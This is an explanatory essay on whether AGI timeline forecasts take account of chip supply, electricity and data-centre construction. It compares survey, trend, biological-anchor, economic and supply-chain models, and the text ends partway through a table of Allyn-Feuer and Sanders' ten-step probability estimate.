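# Do AGI forecasts need a model of chips, power and construction, and how would one be built?

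## What does an AGI forecast predict, and which physical inputs lie behind it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, uses nearly the same definition, which also appears in OpenAI's founding charter. Governments, investors and AI companies want to know when such a system will arrive. Some forecasters survey researchers, some pool many people's guesses on a prediction platform, some extend a past trend, and some estimate how much processing power AI developers will have.

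The physical input to AGI is processing power, or compute, which comes from specialised chips housed in data centres. The largest data centres draw as much electricity as a city. Many forecasters give a year for AGI without mentioning any of this. Whether the omission is a fault depends on what exactly they are predicting and how much that relies on the hardware.

### What the date is a date of

Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions in current use. Some go beyond AGI, such as one that requires a system to match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. Transformative AI, another common target, means AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Prediction platforms tend to set a lower bar because they need questions that can be settled, and a concrete test is usually easier to meet than the broad idea behind it. On Metaculus, one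 such platform, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, but Sarma and colleagues warn that its criteria are less demanding than many definitions.

The best evidence that wording moves the date comes from a large survey of AI researchers. In the autumn of 2023 Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Of these, 1,714 answered a question about the point at which unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Another question, which 774 people answered, asked when machines could do the same for every *occupation*, which the survey called full automation of labour. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The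 average reaches 50 per cent in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. (A similar survey one year earlier had given 2060 and 2164.)

That is a gap of 69 years between two questions that look nearly synonymous, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Machines may be able to do a job long before employers let them, but the survey as worded excludes that delay, because both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". Sarma and colleagues nevertheless describe the later date as one that requires economic deployment. Language models drafted most of their text and people checked it, and this looks like an error the checkers missed.

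Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and do not claim to know its cause. Some respondents may have taken the occupations question to include adoption anyway, or considered manual work when answering it but not when answering the tasks question. The occupations question also followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking through particular jobs may lead people to give later dates. Only the tasks question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption.

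The wording of a single question also affected the answers. Half of the respondents named the year in which the chance would reach a given level, and the other half named the chance for a given year. The 50% point for machines that do every task was 17 years away in the first format and 34 in the second. The published 2047 combines the two, so it is less certain than it looks. It is also not a date for AGI, since a system that does most valuable work could arrive well before one that does every task.

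A forecast can also be about when a capability first exists or about when people use it everywhere. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a system first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is deployed in ordinary products and when it measurably affects jobs and output. The delays between these stages vary a lot. American factories saw the productivity gains of electrification two to four decades after they began to adopt it, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on employment before 2045 might both be right.

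These stages also need different amounts of hardware. For AGI to exist, one laboratory needs enough chips to develop the system and run some copies. For AGI to do a large part of the world's work, every working copy needs chips, which could require far more of them. A forecaster who neglects chips might still get the earlier date about right but be badly wrong about the later one. Even feasibility depends partly on hardware. In their questions on narrower tasks, Grace and colleagues counted a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it in less than a year if it chose to, and those resources include compute.

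### From money to running chips

The chain from investment to capability starts with spending on AI chips and data centres, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts at close to $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output. Epoch AI is a research organisation that produces most of the public figures on this subject. It estimates hardware stocks from company filings, satellite images and permits, often with wide error bars.

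The money buys chips, which do arithmetic. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. Researchers measure the size of a training run in total FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a theoretical top speed of 1,979 trillion low-precision operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Eight billion people each doing one operation a second would need almost three days to do what the chip does in one second at that speed.

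Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

This is a measure of theoretical speed, and it can mislead. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's stock of chips grew 2.6-fold measured in 8-bit operations, but 4.6-fold measured by how much work it could do serving AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. The Russian technology site iXBT explains in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) that the agent measure assumes a model already holding 262,000 tokens (fragments of words) in memory, and that under this load the size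 and speed of a chip's memory and its links to other chips matter as much as raw arithmetic. The higher figure is also theoretical. When Epoch AI checked its index on a real model, Nvidia's GB300 delivered about half of the calculated throughput. Still, H100-equivalents alone are not enough to estimate how many AI agents could work at once.

A delivered chip can't be used until it has a building, a power supply and permission for both. Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but nobody outside the industry knows exactly how many were running. In its newsletter, Epoch AI assumes a three-month delay between sale and use, which gives about 16 million; a six-month delay gives 12 million. The stock grows so fast that a three-month delay reduces the number in use by a fifth. The delay also changes over time. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported an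 installation time of about three months in May 2025 and of "weeks" by the end of that year.

Builders measure a data centre's size by the electrical power it uses. A gigawatt is a billion watts, about what a city like San Diego needs. The largest site that Epoch AI knew of in November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Its computers draw 1.25 gigawatts.

That last figure is IT power, the electricity used by the computers alone. Facility power is the electricity used by the whole site, including cooling, lighting and losses. According to Epoch AI, at a site full of recent Nvidia systems running at peak load, a server needs 1.53 times as much power as the AI chips inside it. Switches and other computing equipment multiply that by 1.14, and cooling and losses multiply it again by 1.4. Facility power is therefore 2.44 times the power used by the AI chips,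 so about 41 of every 100 watts entering the site reach an AI chip. Across the 99 sites in Epoch AI's data, IT power totals 15.7 gigawatts and facility power totals 20.4 gigawatts.

Confusing IT power with facility power can greatly change an estimate. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 but didn't say which kind. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that OpenAI meant IT power, and its median estimate is 1.74 million H100-equivalents. If OpenAI meant facility power, the estimate falls to just over a million.

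Sites also differ in how much compute they get from each megawatt. The Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves the AI developer Anthropic, has 1,037 megawatts of IT power and 818,000 H100-equivalents. The Oracle site at Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, has 824 megawatts and 1,019,000 H100-equivalents. Amazon built New Carlisle around its own Trainium2 chip, which does less arithmetic per watt than Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

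### Who gets the compute, and what they do with it

AI compute is concentrated in a few companies and countries. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the compute supplied since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

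The developers of the most capable systems mostly use chips they don't own. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for the end of 2025 of 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's frontier laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The order at the top is uncertain, since the range for DeepMind runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million. Together, the five used about 6 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents probably running. Much of the rest did other work, such as choosing posts and advertisements for social media feeds. World compute is therefore a poor proxy for the compute that frontier developers use, and those developers can grow for a while just by taking a larger share of the total.

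An AI firm can use the same chips to train new models, run experiments or serve users (inference). In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research and development, after giving research a larger share in 2024. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. If that continues, research may get a shrinking share of each firm's chips, though paying users also bring in money to buy more chips.

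Epoch AI found that the final training run, which produces the model a company releases, uses only a minority of the research compute at both OpenAI and the Chinese developer MiniMax. Most of the rest goes to experiments and unreleased models. "Training compute" usually refers to the final run alone, so forecasters who track only that can miss growth in the total. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, for example, but Epoch AI thinks it likely that GPT-5 took more compute to develop once experiments are included, because OpenAI's yearly spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion to about $9 billion.

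The last link joins compute to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get a more capable system out of the same compute. How much each contributes has long been disputed. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much slower AI would have advanced over the previous ten years if there had been half as much of a given input. Respondents thought that halving the fall in the cost of computing would have hurt progress most, and halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress least. But the differences were modest, and so many people answered 0 or 100 per cent that Grace and colleagues suspect some misread the question. The effects of compute and algorithmic progress are also hard to separate, because researchers test new methods by running experiments on chips.

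### Three ways to treat hardware in a forecast

Some forecasters leave hardware out. The survey date of 2047 is an average of what people believed. Some of them surely had chips in mind, but the published curve has no variable for chip supply. If a war halved chip production tomorrow, researchers would have to run the survey again to find out how far the date should move.

Other forecasts include hardware only implicitly, because they extend a trend that growing compute helped produce. A common example is the trend in time horizon, which is the length of task that AI systems complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Developers had more compute every year over the period these trends cover. OpenAI's stock of compute, for example, grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Anyone who extends the trend assumes that such growth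 will continue or that something else will make up for slower growth.

There are arithmetical reasons to doubt the first of these, and extrapolating from task lengths leaves them out. In an example from Epoch AI's newsletter, two leading developers hold 20 per cent of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total. After five years they hold about 80 per cent, and from then on they can grow little faster than the world does. The world total also seems to be slowing. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts its growth at 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, which counts only newly sold chips, finds growth of 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Total capacity cannot grow faster than the additions to it for long, and its 2.6-fold rise in the year to mid-2026 is about what one would expect as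 its growth falls towards the lower rate.

The remaining option is a structural model of the hardware, in which the forecaster represents chip output, power supply and other inputs separately and computes the result from them. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a much-discussed scenario of rapid AI progress, even divides up the leading company's chips: 35 per cent for research experiments, 20 per cent for generating training data, and only 5 to 10 per cent for running the AI researchers. A critic can dispute any one of these numbers without rejecting the others. But a structural model requires many assumptions, and a mistake in one of them can move the forecast date just as a break in a trend can.

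## What do the best-known forecasts assume about hardware?

Some well-known forecasts include neither chips nor electricity in their calculations, so they would give the same date even if every chip factory stopped expanding tomorrow or no grid could take on another data centre. Others have a term for compute, but the forecaster would have to decide how much to lower it in either case. Only one calculates how many chips the factories can make, and none treats the grid as a limit.

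### Forecasts with no hardware term

Grace and colleagues' dates of 2047 and 2116 are averaged opinions, fixed on the day people gave them. Forecasters on Metaculus can revise their answers when they hear of a chip shortage. In July 2026, their median date for the first general AI system was October 2032. But two people can both answer 2032 for different reasons, one expecting compute to keep multiplying and the other expecting AGI to need little more of it. The median doesn't show how many forecasters hold each view, so nobody can use it to work out how a shortage would affect when AGI arrives.

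Extensions of the time-horizon trend do have an equation. METR, a research organisation, measures time horizons at a 50 per cent success rate, mostly on software tasks. If the horizon is h today and doubles every d months, then after t months it is:

h × 2^(t/d)

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated the horizon's doubling time at 89 days since 2024, compared with about seven months since 2019. In May 2026 it reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, though it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Going from 16 hours to 160, about a working month, takes 3.3 doublings, which is 13 months if the horizon doubles every four months and 23 months if it doubles every seven.

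Time is this formula's only variable. If chip deliveries collapsed, the forecast would stay the same until new measurements lowered the slope. The forecaster must also choose which horizon counts as the goal. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), wonders whether automating coding would require a horizon of one month or one of 100 years. Reaching the longer horizon would take ten more doublings, or about three and a half years at four months each. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) adds hardware to the formula by linking the trend to a forecast of OpenAI's compute.

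A cruder method is to extend AI revenue until it rivals the world economy. AI Futures Project starts from about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, assumes 4.1-fold annual growth, and reaches $100 trillion around the end of 2031. It gives this result some weight, but not much. Revenue would have to grow 5,000-fold in six years. If world computing capacity kept growing at its recent rate of 2.6-fold a year, it would grow about 300-fold over the same period. Each chip would therefore have to earn about 16 times as much as it does now, or AI firms would have to find chips elsewhere, and the extrapolation includes neither condition.

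### Compute as something money buys

Earlier forecasts began with hardware. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the operations per second of computers with those of a human brain and predicted human-level AI by 2010, a date he later moved to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same approach around 2000 and predicted it for the late 2020s.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, replaced the cost of running a brain with the cost of training one. Her *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) gives dates for transformative AI. Epoch AI, in a guide to her framework, describes compute as its key bottleneck. She estimated how much compute the training would take, then how much a developer could afford in each year:

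affordable effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic progress

Effective compute is compute adjusted for better methods. If a new method halves the operations needed for the same result, each real FLOP counts as two. Nobody knows how much training a transformative system needs, so Cotra expressed the requirement as a probability distribution, built from several comparisons with biology. For example, the computation in a human brain over the first 30 years of life comes to about 10²⁴ FLOP, and other comparisons give far higher figures. She put 90 per cent of the weight on these comparisons and kept 10 per cent for the possibility that all of them are too low. The chance of transformative AI by a given year is the share of the distribution that lies below the effective compute a developer can afford that year, and her median was 2050.

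Hardware enters this equation as a price and a budget. The Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* lists the hardware inputs as yearly multiples for willingness to spend, the price of compute and the length of training runs. (It also reports that, compared with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025, Cotra had set the growth of effective compute too low.) If chip plants stopped growing or electricity ran short, a user of the model could slow the fall in price or cap the budget, but would have to guess the size of the adjustment.

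These guesses strongly affect the output. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, by Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, put estimates of compute prices and spending from superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, into Cotra's model. The model gave about a 35 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly, the median superforecaster said 3.75 per cent. Their views on compute prices and spending therefore cannot explain most of their doubt. They may have thought that training would require much more compute than Cotra estimated, or that compute alone would not be enough.

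Tom Davidson's takeoff model (2023) kept Cotra's way of setting the requirement and added a feedback loop. He divided research on AI software and hardware into many tasks. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more of those tasks, so more research gets done. That research yields better algorithms and chips, which raise effective compute further. One important parameter is the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20 per cent of the tasks and AI that can do all of them. If the gap is small, AI moves quickly from the first level to the second.

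Davidson's median requirement for AGI was 10³⁶ FLOP. The largest training run at the end of 2024 used about 5 × 10²⁵, according to an estimate used by Epoch AI. Effective compute therefore had to grow about 20-billion-fold, ignoring small differences in how the two figures count algorithmic progress. That takes just over ten years if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and nearly 22 if it grows threefold. AI Futures Project reports that Davidson's model originally gave 2040 for AGI, and that updating it with the faster growth seen since then moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

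Hardware research works in such models through a growth equation that economists use for ideas in general. Epoch AI writes it out in *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the world economy. If H is the computing that a dollar buys and I is yearly spending on hardware research, then:

growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × I^λ

The number θ sets the starting speed. A positive φ means that each improvement makes the next one harder to find. A λ below 1 means that doubling the research budget less than doubles the speed. Epoch AI's default for λ is 0.14, so doubling spending raises the growth of hardware efficiency only from 27.5 per cent a year to about 30. Efficiency grows at a constant rate only if research input keeps growing, and it then grows λ/φ times as fast as the input. Davidson estimated this ratio at 5.2, with a range from 4.3 to 7.1, using graphics chips sold between 2006 and 2022. The equation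 covers how good chips are for their price but has no term for how many a factory can produce.

*GATE* goes further than its predecessors by calculating investment rather than assuming it. An imaginary planner runs the world economy and divides each year's output among consumption, ordinary capital, compute, hardware research and software research. The planner also divides compute between training AI and running it. The planner's aim is to maximize consumption over many decades, with later consumption counting for less. An increase in effective compute lets AI do more tasks, which raises output and leaves more to invest.

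In the model, the share of tasks that AI can do rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. For example, if full automation needs 10³⁶ FLOP and the rise spans a factor of 10,000 in compute, the share starts to rise at 10³² FLOP. Each tenfold increase after that adds a quarter of the tasks that AI could not do at 10³² FLOP. According to AI Futures Project, the model gives 2034 for AGI with its median settings.

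Chips wear out or become obsolete at 30 per cent a year in this model, so a complete halt in deliveries would halve the stock in a little over two years. Software improvements apply to every chip already installed, while hardware improvements reach only new ones. Expanding quickly costs extra. If new chips in a year amount to a fraction g of the existing stock, their cost rises by a factor of:

((1 + a × g)^χ − 1) / (χ × a × g)

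With the default values (a is two years and χ is 4), adding a tenth of the stock in a year costs about 1.3 times the normal price. Adding half costs 3.75 times the normal price, and doubling the stock costs ten times. Epoch AI based the two years on 635 factory projects, which typically took between 1.6 and 2.2 years from construction to production. The exponent of 4 reflects a judgement that the stock of chips is harder to expand than other capital.

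This is the closest the model comes to representing a factory. In the model, more money always buys more chips immediately, however high the price, whereas a real buyer can't get next month's chips from a plant that will open in two years. A user who wants to simulate stalled factories can raise a or χ, but the planner may still choose to pay because automating the economy is worth so much. Epoch AI's best-known result from the model is that the world should immediately invest about $25 trillion in AI, more than a fifth of the world's annual output. That amount is optimal for a planner who knows how automation will go. Epoch AI warns that the setup may overstate growth substantially, since real firms capture only part of the benefit of their research, and offers optional settings to account for this and for uncertainty.

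The model's only physical ceiling is Epoch AI's assumption that computing could use at most 1 per cent of the energy the Earth gives off as heat, which allows 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year. The 16 million H100-equivalents probably running at the end of 2025 could do about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP a year. The ceiling is some 400 million times higher, so it cannot affect any date in the next few decades. Epoch AI lists electricity supply and chip manufacturing capacity among the constraints to add in future, and says they could substantially change the timing.

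The paper is inconsistent about the model's inputs, so anyone rerunning the model would need to check them. For example, the ceiling on software efficiency is 10,000 times the 2025 level in a table but 100,000 times in the accompanying text.

### Compute as something factories make

The compute forecast that Romeo Dean wrote for AI 2027 in April 2025 starts instead with suppliers. Dean multiplied the yearly improvement in chip efficiency, 1.35, by the yearly growth in chip output, 1.65, to get total growth of about 2.25 times a year. At that rate, the world's stock would grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027.

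The figure for chip output depends on the slowest of three inputs: silicon wafers, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Factories make processors on the wafers, and packaging joins each processor to HBM, which is made by stacking memory chips. Dean thought wafers would be plentiful until 2027, since AI chips had used at most 3 per cent of the relevant lines at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in 2023, so packaging and memory would limit output. He expected the capacity for each to double every year, but divided that growth by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to package and newer memory is harder to stack. The result, after rounding, is growth by a factor of 1.65 a year. From 2028 he expected a shortage of wafers to slow the growth in chip output to about 1.25. Multiplied by the same efficiency gain, this would be growth of about 1.7 a year.

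Dean's forecast can be used to estimate the effect of a halt in factory expansion. Dean projected that factories would produce chips equal in area to 16 million H100s in 2026 and 25 million in 2027, and that each unit of area made in 2027 would be 2.4 times as fast as an H100. If output stayed at 16 million, the chips made in 2027 would be equivalent to 38 million H100s instead of 60 million, and the total stock at the end of that year would be equivalent to 78 million instead of 100 million. A one-year freeze would therefore reduce the stock by only about a fifth, because existing chips would remain in use and new designs would still be faster. A longer freeze would reduce it by much more.

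Dean also forecast that the leading developer's share of world compute would rise about 1.5-fold a year, from roughly 5 per cent to 20 per cent, so that its own compute would grow 3.4-fold a year. He described his estimates of production and distribution as uncertain but informed, and his estimate of how the company would divide its chips internally as only a best guess.

Dean considered electricity only at the end, when he multiplied the number of chips by the power each needs and got about 60 gigawatts for the world's AI in December 2027, 50 of them in the United States. No step in the forecast reduces the number of chips if there isn't enough power, and none accounts for permits. He estimated that the American part would be about 3.5 per cent of the country's generating capacity, which he expected to rise from 1,280 to 1,350 gigawatts. But by his own figures AI was using at most 15 gigawatts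 worldwide in 2025, so AI in the United States would need at least 35 gigawatts more, which is half of the expected increase in capacity.

Money and politics have a similar role. World spending on AI data centres reaches $1 trillion in 2027 because that is roughly what the projected chips would cost. Dean extended the leading developer's recent growth to $140 billion of revenue and $100 billion of compute costs in that year. He kept China's share of world compute at around 12 per cent because he assumed the United States would continue to enforce its export controls poorly. The forecast has no branch in which a new export rule or a blockade of Taiwan cuts supply.

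The compute forecast doesn't produce a date for AGI. A companion model produced one for a superhuman coder, but AI Futures Project later acknowledged that software progress in that model depended on researchers' labour and not on the compute available for their experiments. So although the compute forecast has the most detailed supply chain of the forecasts, a shortage in it would have had little effect on the companion model's date.

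### Compute as a curve supplied from outside

The *AI Futures Model*, the successor published in December 2025, roughly reverses this arrangement, in that compute strongly affects the date but the model no longer includes factories. The user supplies the leading developer's compute for each year, and the model takes it as given.

The main result is the date of an "automated coder", a system that could replace a developer's entire coding staff. This is a narrower goal than AGI. AI Futures Project starts from METR's time-horizon trend but relates the horizon to effective compute instead of calendar time. It then chooses a horizon that would amount to an automated coder and calculates when effective compute will be high enough to reach it. Less compute delays that date because it means smaller training runs and fewer experiments, and fewer experiments slow algorithmic progress. Later stages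 cover the automation of "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, and then AI improving itself.

The project's comparison with its earlier model shows the effect of the compute curve. With median settings, the forecast date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. Slower assumed growth in compute and staff accounts for about one of the five years, and the new term for experiment compute accounts for about another. Roughly two come from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding, and the rest comes from other revised parameters.

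The AI Futures Project names limits on chip production, investment and energy as reasons why growth may slow. Its model has no variable for any of these, so a user who expects a power shortage in 2028 must separately estimate its effect on the leading developer's compute. The model also omits the possibility that AI could speed up chip design and manufacture. Eli Lifland, a co-author, thinks this could matter in the years after coding is fully automated. His median for that milestone is mid-2032, about a year and a half later than the model's, mainly because he allows for possible mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data.

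An assumption unrelated to hardware can matter more than any of the hardware assumptions. The project's forecasters expect each doubling of the time horizon to need less progress than the one before, because AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an unlimited horizon. If the doublings stay equally hard, Kokotajlo's date for an automated coder becomes five years later, 2034. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that the parameter controlling this can move the date from 2028 to 2049. This sensitivity is a good reason not to trust the year this model gives, even with a precise hardware forecast as input.

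METR's alternative to the *AI Futures Model* has eight parameters instead of 33. Its median forecast for automating more than 99 per cent of AI research and development, again a different milestone from AGI, is late 2032. But METR states that this holds "at current rates of compute growth and algorithmic progress". The simpler model is easier to understand and less sensitive to the shape of the time-horizon trend, but it is no more useful for judging whether the chips will arrive.

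In the first quarter of 2026, AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier, mainly because AI had improved at coding faster over the previous three to five months than the group had expected. It cited METR's measurements and the revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which had passed $2.5 billion a year by early February.

### The inputs side by side

In the table, "growth rate" means the forecaster chose a yearly rate or curve, and "modelled" means the forecast computes the quantity from its causes. The survey and Metaculus rows read "absent" throughout because their published dates are not calculated from inputs.

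| Forecast and what it dates | Chips | Power | Permits | Geopolitics | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues: all tasks, all occupations | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Metaculus: first general AI system | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| METR's trend: length of task | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Cotra: transformative AI | Growth rate, as a falling price | Absent | Absent | Absent | Growth rate |
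| Davidson: AGI | Efficiency modelled through research | Absent | Absent | Absent | Growth rate |
| *GATE*: automation of all tasks | Modelled through research and the extra cost of fast expansion | Absent, apart from a remote heat limit | Absent | Absent | Modelled |
| AI 2027 compute forecast: chip stock, no AGI date | Modelled from packaging, memory and wafers | Computed from chips, never a limit | Absent | Fixed share for China | Growth rate |
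| AI Futures Project: automated coder and later stages | Growth rate for total compute | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| METR's simpler model: 99% of AI research | Growth rate for total compute | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

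## Does a forecast need a hardware model to be reliable?

About 70 per cent of the events that a reliable forecaster calls 70 per cent likely will happen, and the same holds for other probabilities. Statisticians call this calibration, and they need many forecasts with known outcomes to check it. Weather services have thousands, but AGI forecasters have none and will have only one when AGI arrives. If it arrives in 2033, someone who gave that date or earlier a 60 per cent chance will look better than someone who gave it 30 per cent, but a single event can't show whether either of them was well calibrated.

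Nobody can show directly that AGI forecasts with a hardware model are more reliable than those without one, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

### What can replace a track record

Sarma and colleagues found no resolved AGI forecasts and no systematic attempt by outsiders to replicate Cotra's model or Davidson's. Critics have argued about Cotra's assumptions, but no outsider has set out to reproduce her results or look for coding errors. The Forecasting Research Institute put superforecasters' inputs into her model, and AI Futures Project reported an updated run of Davidson's. Rerunning a model with new inputs assumes its equations are correct, so it is a weaker check than replication.

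The RAND team acknowledges that the review, whose text was mostly drafted by language models, was not systematic. The team could have missed a replication, but is very unlikely to have missed a resolved AGI forecast.

Older predictions offer little evidence that forecasts are reliable. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions in which experts' dates looked no different from those of non-experts or those in predictions that had already failed.

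Without a track record to go on, a reader can check whether a forecaster states the assumptions, how far the date moves when one of them changes, and how well the same method predicted smaller things that have already happened. Sarma and colleagues want tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months ahead to test how well methods predict such things. IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, sponsored a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015 which showed that scoring forecasts can identify people and methods that do much better than the baseline.

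A hardware model does fairly well by these standards. Its author has to write down a growth rate for memory chips, say, and anyone can compare it with what the factories made a year later. But a person could forecast chips perfectly and still be badly wrong about AGI, because they were wrong about how much compute AGI needs. Sarma and colleagues rate compute trends among the most robust signals about AI and specific AGI dates among the least robust. They also warn that compute is necessary for capability but not sufficient. (Their ratings describe how consistent and independent a signal is, which is different from how well it predicts a date.)

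### What a trend can't see coming

The case for modelling hardware is that a trend holds only while its causes do. A forecaster who extrapolates time horizons won't see a supply limit coming and will be slow to notice it afterwards. Suppose they fit a growth rate to the latest two years of data, and the true rate then suddenly halves. A year later, their fitted rate will still be three-quarters of the old one, because half of the data comes from before the change. Sarma and colleagues list compute bottlenecks, tighter credit, public backlash and regulation among the things that could end the current run of progress, and none of these would necessarily show up in past benchmark scores.

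A hardware model can give earlier warning of changes in supply. Because factories take about two years to build, counting the ones under construction today gives a forecaster information about supply two years from now that past growth rates don't.

Beyond that, the advantage shrinks, because every structural model of hardware extrapolates a trend somewhere. Even Dean's supply model for AI 2027 had to assume growth rates for packaging and memory. Such a model extrapolates something closer to the factory instead of AI capability, which is often an improvement because physical constraints affect how fast a factory can expand.

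Leaving out hardware harms some forecasts more than others, depending on how far ahead they look. It probably does little harm to a forecast of what AI will do next year, because developers already have or have ordered most of the chips they will use. A hardware model would help only a little with a forecast of AGI in 2060, since nobody knows what chip factories will be like in the 2050s. The omission is most serious for forecasts roughly two to ten years ahead. Growth over that period depends on plants and power supplies that companies may or may not build, and many current AGI dates fall within it. The omission also does more harm to forecasts of widespread use than to forecasts of a first system.

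### Why more detail can make a forecast worse

The best argument for leaving a hardware model out of a forecast is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Engineers repeatedly predicted that some obstacle would end the trend, but for decades the industry kept finding ways around these obstacles. A forecaster in 1990 who modelled every known obstacle in chipmaking might well have done worse than one who just extended the trend.

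Moore's law held partly because the semiconductor industry was trying to keep up with it. According to Sarma and colleagues, the American Semiconductor Industry Association used the law as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, which companies, investors and governments used to plan their own work. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A firm that expected its rivals to keep pace had to spend whatever it took to do the same.

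Something similar may be happening with AI chips. The companies that spend the most on data centres are often those that announce the earliest AGI dates, and some may be spending mainly because they are afraid to fall behind. When memory chips run short, their price rises and manufacturers build more plants. A model that includes the shortage but not this response will predict bottlenecks that last too long. However, plants take time to build, and more money can't shorten that time much. Moore's law is also a biased example, because people remember the trends that lasted.

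The other objection is statistical. Each new parameter removes the error of treating a changing quantity as constant, but adds the error of estimating that parameter. Adding chip supply to a forecast helps only if supply is likely to depart from its trend by more than the forecaster's error in predicting it. A forecaster with good data on factory construction can probably meet that condition for the next two years. Someone guessing at a war over Taiwan in the 2030s might not, but may still want to include the possibility to show how much the forecast depends on it.

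### Ten steps to 0.4 per cent

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is one of the most explicit attempts to include chip plants, electricity and war in an AGI forecast. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK. Ted Sanders, a research engineer at OpenAI, had a doctorate in applied physics and had advised semiconductor firms. They entered the paper in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at somewhere between 10 and 45 per cent.

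The contest's definition is much stricter than the one used here. It requires AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean $25 an hour, including robot bodies and a share of the training cost, with the systems already in large-scale use by 2043. A machine as intelligent as a person would not count if it needed enormous computers to run.

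They listed ten things that must happen and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened. The last column of this table shows the running product of these probabilities.

| What must happen by 2043 | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
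| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% | 3.8% |
| Firms invent cheap, capable robots and make them in quantity | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
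| A severe depression doesn't derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

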